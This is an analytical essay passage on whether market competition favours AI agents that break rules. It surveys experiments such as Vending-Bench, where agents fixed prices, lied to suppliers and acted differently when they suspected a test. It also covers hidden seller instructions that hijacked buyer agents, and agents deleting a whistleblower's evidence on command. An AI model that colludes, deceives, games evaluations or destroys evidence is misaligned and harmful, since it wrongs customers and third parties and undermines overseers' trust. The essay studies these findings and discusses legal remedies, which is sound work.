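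The trade magazine Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the contest, Sol two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Kimi K3 broke the fewest agreements and finished behind the other two, but the agreements were to overcharge customers. The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of rule-breaking, because a seller that breaks a price-fixing deal is moving back towards what the law requires.

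Much of the coverage wrongly presented Opus 5 as the winner. TechFeed's summary draws on a RuntimeWire article whose headline described Opus 5 as colluding with its rivals "to win". TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 set its record of $11,182 in competitive operation, and Vending Times gave the same figure as the highest average balance in the contest. Andon Labs' leaderboard and its September post both place the figure in the single-player test. Opus 5 had no competitors in that test, so breaking promises to them can't have contributed to its record, though inventing supplier bids may have. When it did have rivals, it earned about $4,000 less than its record and came second.

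In September, Andon Labs put Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in four games together, and none of them colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three deceived suppliers, and Grok 4.7, which came last by a small margin, also lied to its rivals. Because no agent followed the rules, the results can't show whether a compliant one would have lost.

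AI sellers can also keep prices high without any agreement, so a count of cartels would miss them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, with no way to message one another. Prices settled above the competitive level, though they were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so this kind of pricing can harm customers without either seller breaking the rules.

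### Agents that suspect a test

The agents often write that they are in a simulation, and this affects how they behave. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It also wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 went along with one cartel after reasoning that the simulation allowed it.

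On another occasion, Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that its better conduct seemed to come from fear of bad consequences, whereas an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about ethics and integrity. If that is right, Opus 4.8 is close to the loosely constrained agent of the selection argument, and its conduct could get worse once it learned that management never acts on violations.

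Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, though it was willing to lie to suppliers and fix prices. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, rather than how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one test. A more ordinary possible explanation is that insurance fraud is a familiar crime, while many honest people bluff in negotiations.

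Suspicion can also make an agent a worse trader. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a post in which Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, knew it was taking the test. It had read the Vending-Bench paper and recalled that every product had a reference price and a basic level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, haggled weakly and ranked 12th.

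A model may cheat more than it would in a real shop if it thinks no real person will suffer, or less if it thinks it is being tested. The rate of misconduct on Vending-Bench is therefore a doubtful guide to the rate in real businesses, regardless of the financial results.

### Changing the penalties

Whereas Vending-Bench compares different models, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared the same models before and after training, which removes most of the differences in skill between companies' models. Small language models competed in simulated contests for customers, votes and attention on social media. In the sales contest, two agents each wrote a pitch for the same product, and a simulated audience chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages.

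Training the models raised their sales by 6.3 per cent, but deceptive marketing also rose by 14.0 per cent. In the election contest, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

Competition changed the agents' conduct, as it did at the Chilean inspection stations, and the dishonesty emerged without anyone designing it. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra sales came from the lies, because training also made the pitches more persuasive in legitimate ways.

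The simulated customers chose based on the pitch and never received the product. On Amazon, a seller with a misleading description would get bad reviews and returns. By El and Zou's figures, a seller that made 1,000 sales before training would make 1,063 after it, so 63 returns would cancel the gain. The election result may carry over to the real world better than the sales result, because voters can't take back their votes and may not find out for years that a claim was false.

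In *MemeEconomy*, the agents that made the fewest harmful choices finished on top, but the simulation penalised harm, so this result may not contradict El and Zou. Suppose a harmful choice earns an agent 10 points more than a harmless one. If the simulation deducts an average of 15 points for it, the most careful agent will tend to win, and if it deducts 5, the most harmful one will. The estimates of how often real firms are caught and how much they lose vary by a factor of ten or more, so they can't show which deduction is more realistic.

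A designer can also penalise cheating by requiring a warranty. In Shapiro's earlier example, a seller charged $102 for a product that cost $100 to make well or $60 to make badly. If the seller must refund every buyer who complains, each shoddy sale saves $40 but risks $102, so cheating is profitable only if fewer than about 39 per cent of cheated buyers claim their money back. The warranty deters cheating only if the seller honours it, and on Vending-Bench, agents refused refunds or promised them and kept the money.

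Public ratings have a similar weakness. They punish a seller only while it keeps the same name, so an AI agent that can open a new account under a new name can escape its bad ratings, like the Amazon seller who drops a humidifier with a ruined reputation and starts selling a dental flosser.

Penalties also depend on how well the other side can spot a trick. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents shop for customers and other AI agents sell to them. Some sellers used fake credentials, invented popularity or hidden instructions aimed at the buyer's AI. When the buyers ran on GPT-4o, the strongest hidden instructions diverted all payments to the dishonest seller. With only the buyers' model changed to Claude Sonnet 4, none of the tricks worked. Both models are now old, but sellers' tricks will have improved along with the buyers.

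### Letting the market choose the agents

In most of these experiments, researchers choose the competitors, and an agent that does badly only gets a low score. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* comes closer to the selection argument because success in the market decided which of 20 agents continued. But its design guarantees that traits persist, which is the weakest part of the argument when applied to companies. It also guarantees that the market removes weak performers quickly, while the productivity studies found that real markets often don't.

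A population of 20 is small enough for luck to outweigh a real advantage. In the Moran process, a standard biological model of this effect, one individual at each step leaves a copy of itself, which replaces another individual chosen at random. More successful individuals are more likely to leave copies. Suppose 2 of the 20 agents cheat. If cheating makes no difference to success, the cheats take over the whole population 10 per cent of the time. If cheating makes an agent 10 per cent more successful, they take over about 20 per cent of the time and otherwise die out.

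In a market of 1,000 agents that also starts with a tenth of them cheating, the same 10 per cent advantage leads to a takeover by cheats more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A single run with 20 agents is weak evidence whichever type survives, so a researcher would have to repeat it many times and compare how often cheats take over with the 10 per cent expected from luck alone. Small simulations will also tend to understate the effect of selection in a market with thousands of agents, provided the gain from cheating and the penalties are the same in both.

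## Which findings about firms carry over to AI agents

Researchers programmed a simulation to select among 20 agents by market success. Hendrycks argues that the ordinary market for AI systems selects among them without anyone programming it to. If he is right, the evidence on firms could be a poor guide to AI agents, because firms change slowly, while anyone with an AI system's files can copy it almost at once.

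### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary, because companies will give them different goals and limits. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing systems, reuse data and training methods, and imitate competitors. Some systems will also spread further than others, because more people adopt them. In his example, users abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design also spread through a competitor's product.

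He argues that this process works through human choice, so human choice doesn't stop it. A company under competitive pressure adopts whichever agent serves it best. But agents that only seem useful will also find buyers, and agents that staff rely on every day will outlast those they can easily switch off. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, since others will sell less careful agents that do better.

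Hendrycks grounds the argument in the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. A standard form is

change in z̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] ÷ w̄

Here z is 1 for an agent that breaks rules and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z) is positive if rule-breakers leave more copies on average than others. E(w × Δz) is the average effect of changes between an agent and its copies, such as retraining. Suppose 20 of 100 agents break rules and leave 1.1 copies each, while the other 80 leave one each. The rule-breakers' share rises from 20 to 21.6 per cent. If developers also retrain a tenth of the rule-breakers' copies to obey, the share falls to 19.4 per cent.

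Lewontin's conditions make the formula relevant to AI, but they don't show that rule-breaking agents get copied more, or that retraining is too weak to offset that advantage. Hendrycks's historical evidence is that developers moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands. Developers gave up transparency for performance, but this doesn't show that buyers prefer agents that break the law.

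### Why breeding is not a full answer

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that AI will therefore be selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek by killing aggressive animals or refusing to breed from them. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so AI is a domesticated species. It would go feral only if systems began copying themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich agree would be gravely dangerous.

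They also consider whether competition could override the breeders' choices, and offer aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators require it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

This is a good reply to the prediction that competition will breed agents with a drive to survive and dominate. It is a weaker reply to the selection argument about rule-breaking, which requires only that buyers profit when an agent breaks a rule. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. Aviation is also the easy case, because an unsafe plane endangers the airline's own customers. A company whose agent hides profits from the tax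 authority benefits from the violation, like the New York driver who wanted an easy emissions test.

They add that AI developers borrow so freely from one another that lines of descent become tangled, which makes the process less like natural selection. That is true, but it offers little reassurance about rule-breaking, which spread among firms faster through copying than through selection.

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They object that AI has many breeders. A developer may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many breeders is still not blind. He notes that medieval farmers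 bred crops without any central programme, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that one type of AI will take over. He grants that some people will breed harmful AI, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but traces the harm to human intentions. Even if he is right about the cause, a compliant firm could still lose contracts to such an agent.

### What agents do when a rule costs money

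Researchers can test how far current agents resemble the loosely constrained agent of the selection argument. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under a state rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery. When the rule was a plain command and the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

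The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 per cent to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 48 per cent for its Gemma 4 and 93 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, while five models still complied every time. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a fine of that size could deter a calculating buyer only if it was certain. With a $7,200 fine, breaking the rule loses money on average once the chance of an audit exceeds one third. When the researchers set that fine and described an audit as "likely", Gemini returned to full compliance.

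Becker's theory explains the recovery but not the collapse, because under that theory a small fine should deter more than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the collapse to a finding from daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Regulators who publish low penalties and low audit rates may be giving some agents a reason to break the rule.

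Other pressures also had large effects. With softer wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent if it also learned that another company had been fined. When an employee pleaded an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. The August abstract of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models complied, so a company can't rely on those descriptions to choose an agent that will comply. An early draft had linked the differences between models to whether developers had trained them mainly for safety or for completing tasks.

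Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, ran a cruder test. He told 16 models to monitor staff messages at a fictional company, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. A whistleblower who had found fraud then wrote from the basement, bleeding, and the chief executive asked the agent to delete the messages. The agents deleted them in 105 of 160 runs, though four models never did. OpenAI's GPT 4.1 deleted the evidence in all ten of its runs, while OpenAI's later GPT 5.2 tried to get help in all ten. Domestication would produce this kind of contrast, but the story is lurid enough that some models may have recognised it as a test.

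In 2026, testers also put twelve models in simulated jobs where following the instructions meant breaking EU data protection or AI law. Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed the law most often, in 54 per cent of runs, and the lowest-ranked model did so in 7 per cent. Because the testers designed the simulated users to push the agents into violations, these figures are better for ranking models than for predicting how they behave at work.

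People may also ask a machine for things they wouldn't ask of a colleague. In the experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people told machine agents how to do tasks that rewarded cheating. They requested more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples instead of spelling out what they wanted. Machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out openly and fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

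A company that wants to break the law has always needed staff who will do it. Some employees refuse, and others obey the law without calculating the odds of being caught, as American managers may have done after the 1977 bribery law. If AI agents replace those employees, a company's compliance will depend more on what its managers want and on how the developer trained the agents.

### Records, tests and hidden violations

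The detection estimates for firms, which range from one fraud in three to about 2 per cent a year, don't apply directly to agents. In some ways agents are easier to catch. A company can log everything an agent writes, and an investigator can give the same agent the same purchasing task a thousand times, which is impossible with a firm's managers. The model's explanation also mentioned the rule it was breaking in 94.5 per cent of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified.

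But the logs usually belong to the company that gains from the violation, and they are no more public than the internal investigations that Soltes counted. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI henchmen could have erasable memories, work behind software that hides their identity, and conceal a crime even from the user, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. The agents would also be less likely to betray their principal in exchange for a plea bargain. Confessions probably expose many cartels, and that source of detection would be lost with agents that never confess.

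Testing before use also has limits. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even careful breeding can go wrong because testers see only outward behaviour and will miss rare failures. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000. A test of 25 tasks has a 2.5 per cent chance of revealing this, and testers need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance. If the agent then handles a million tasks, it will commit about 1,000 violations, possibly before anyone checks its logs.

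Testing can also change which rule-breakers remain. If 100 of 1,000 candidate agents cheat and a test catches 80 of them, 20 cheats remain among 920 agents. That is a great improvement, but those 20 are the ones the test can't detect. Boudry quotes a warning by Müller and colleagues that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He accepts this for AI that reproduces in the wild. For systems under a developer's control, he replies that companies retrain models when they find deception, so deceiving gives them no advantage, but his reply covers only the deception that companies find.

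### Who pays the penalty

An agent owns nothing and can't go to prison, so the loss L has to fall on a person or company. The law could make users liable for what their agents do, as it makes employers liable for employees, or make the developer liable. Either way, the limits on punishing companies still apply. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a company can arrange to have too little money to pay a judgment, and that governments are often immune from lawsuits. A one-person business running a hundred agents could do as much damage as a mid-sized company and have almost nothing to seize.

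An early test of enforcement against AI developers came in late 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how its Claude models broke into real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. According to The Next Web, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests.

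If regulators discover one violation in three, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover deters only violations worth less than 1 per cent of turnover. The larger problem is that both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. A harsh penalty would discourage the next developer from disclosing, and a mild one would do little to deter carelessness. Admati and colleagues found the same trade-off in leniency for companies that confess. Mandatory monitoring by outsiders avoids this trade-off because detection then doesn't depend on the developer choosing to disclose.

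### Many copies with one record

Concern for reputation could prevent more violations by AI agents than by firms. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance a year that a violation by its agent becomes public. Any one company can ignore that risk, but the model's developer should expect about ten scandals a year. If buyers blame the model, each scandal threatens all 10,000 contracts, so the developer has a far stronger reason to prevent violations than any one company.

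Whether buyers would blame the model depends on who was harmed. The developer's customers are the companies that use the agent. An agent that deceives its own user, wastes the user's money or leaks its files causes second-party harm, and customers will leave. An agent that lies to suppliers, pollutes or evades tax on the user's behalf harms third parties from the developer's point of view. Companies caught polluting lost only about as much value as their legal penalties. If the same pattern holds, the market will produce agents that are loyal to their users and much less careful with everyone else, unless users demand better because of their own legal risk.

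That seems a fair description of Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants, which often chose the company's savings over the state's rule. Their behavior also shows where the comparison with dog breeding fails, because breeders select against dogs that bite their owners but may be content with dogs that bite intruders.

### Faster copying and faster correction

Of the findings about firms, the speed of selection carries over least well to AI agents. Under the replicator equation, rule-breaking firms with a 2-percentage-point annual growth advantage need about 110 years to go from a tenth of a market to half. If rule-breaking agents instead gain 2 per cent per generation, and developers or users replace agents weekly, the same shift takes about two years. A rule-breaker with a 5 per cent annual risk of exposure is almost certain to be caught within 110 years, but has only about a 10 per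 cent chance of being caught within two. Compliant agents could therefore disappear before their rivals were exposed.

This happens more slowly because agents mostly work for firms, and firms' customers, contracts and factories don't change hands every week. A rule-breaking method could spread through every company in a trade within days while their market shares hardly moved. The result would look more like the owners Shleifer describes, who start to break the rules and stay in business, than like a wave of bankruptcies.

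A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also retrain it and replace every copy at once, whereas a regulator has to deal with dishonest companies one by one. The developer can no longer do this after releasing a model for anyone to download and modify, because users can keep the old version. Müller and colleagues worry most about such open systems, and for rule-breaking they are right to, because a user who wants an agent that will break rules needs only one version that nobody can recall.

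### Designing agents to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high, so that users don't decide whether an agent breaks the law. The agents would otherwise serve their users loyally. O'Keefe and colleagues base this partly on an old rule that human agents have no duty to obey unlawful instructions. They also compare it to a speed bump, which slows drivers directly instead of relying on the threat of a fine.

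Under this proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but no rights, and they wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly. Core criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on injury matter most, and an agent could sometimes do something that might turn out to be illegal. The proposal treats government as the strongest case for such duties, because human officials can refuse an unlawful order and a bureaucracy of AI henchmen would not.

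"Law-Following AI" predicts that developers will have less reason to build law-following agents if customers find them less useful, and it doesn't claim that such agents would win in an open market. It proposes changing the market. A regulator could test agents before anyone deploys them in sensitive roles. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawbreaking AI agent had tricked them into, which would remove the gain from the deception as well as adding a penalty. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked verified identification showing that it follows the law.

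The refusal to deal is the most interesting of these, because a henchman loses business if it can't prove that it isn't one, even if nobody catches it in a violation. This resembles the condition under which Ao and Wu's model could end with everybody using a constrained AI. But the refusal only works as well as the test used to identify henchmen, and an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested would pass.

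O'Keefe and colleagues also expect obeying the law to become cheaper. An agent that had to consult a human lawyer on every legal question would be slow and expensive, but they think AI systems will soon give good legal advice as fast as the agent works. That would reduce the cost of working out what the law requires, but not the cost of complying, such as the extra $2,400 for a certified vendor.

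#### Objections

Many offences depend on intent, and it isn't clear that an AI has any. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer intent from the agent's instructions and written reasoning, or ask only whether the agent did the forbidden thing. A fraudulent sales claim does the same harm whether or not the seller's AI intended to deceive.

A harder objection, which they acknowledge, is that nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably. Okamoto and colleagues tried the simplest method, telling the models to follow all applicable laws whatever a user asked. This helped several models a great deal. Yet when an employee cited a deadline, eleven of the twelve still complied with the law less than half the time under the softer wording and small fine. Training may work better than an instruction, and GPT 5.2's record in Rivasseau's test is encouraging, but one scenario is little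 evidence on which to base a legal requirement.

The proposal is also least definite about private companies, where the selection argument is strongest because compliant firms mostly lose business to private rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues are confident about what to require of governments but uncertain what to require of private companies before they deploy an agent, because licensing could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. For private companies, the proposal relies more on disclosure and on penalties after the fact, which have the weaknesses that O'Keefe and colleagues describe.

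A national law would also bind only some competitors, as the bans on foreign bribery did. A country that required law-following agents could exclude foreign henchmen from its own government contracts and perhaps from its own markets. It would have much less influence over a tender in a third country, where its companies would bid against rivals the law didn't cover.
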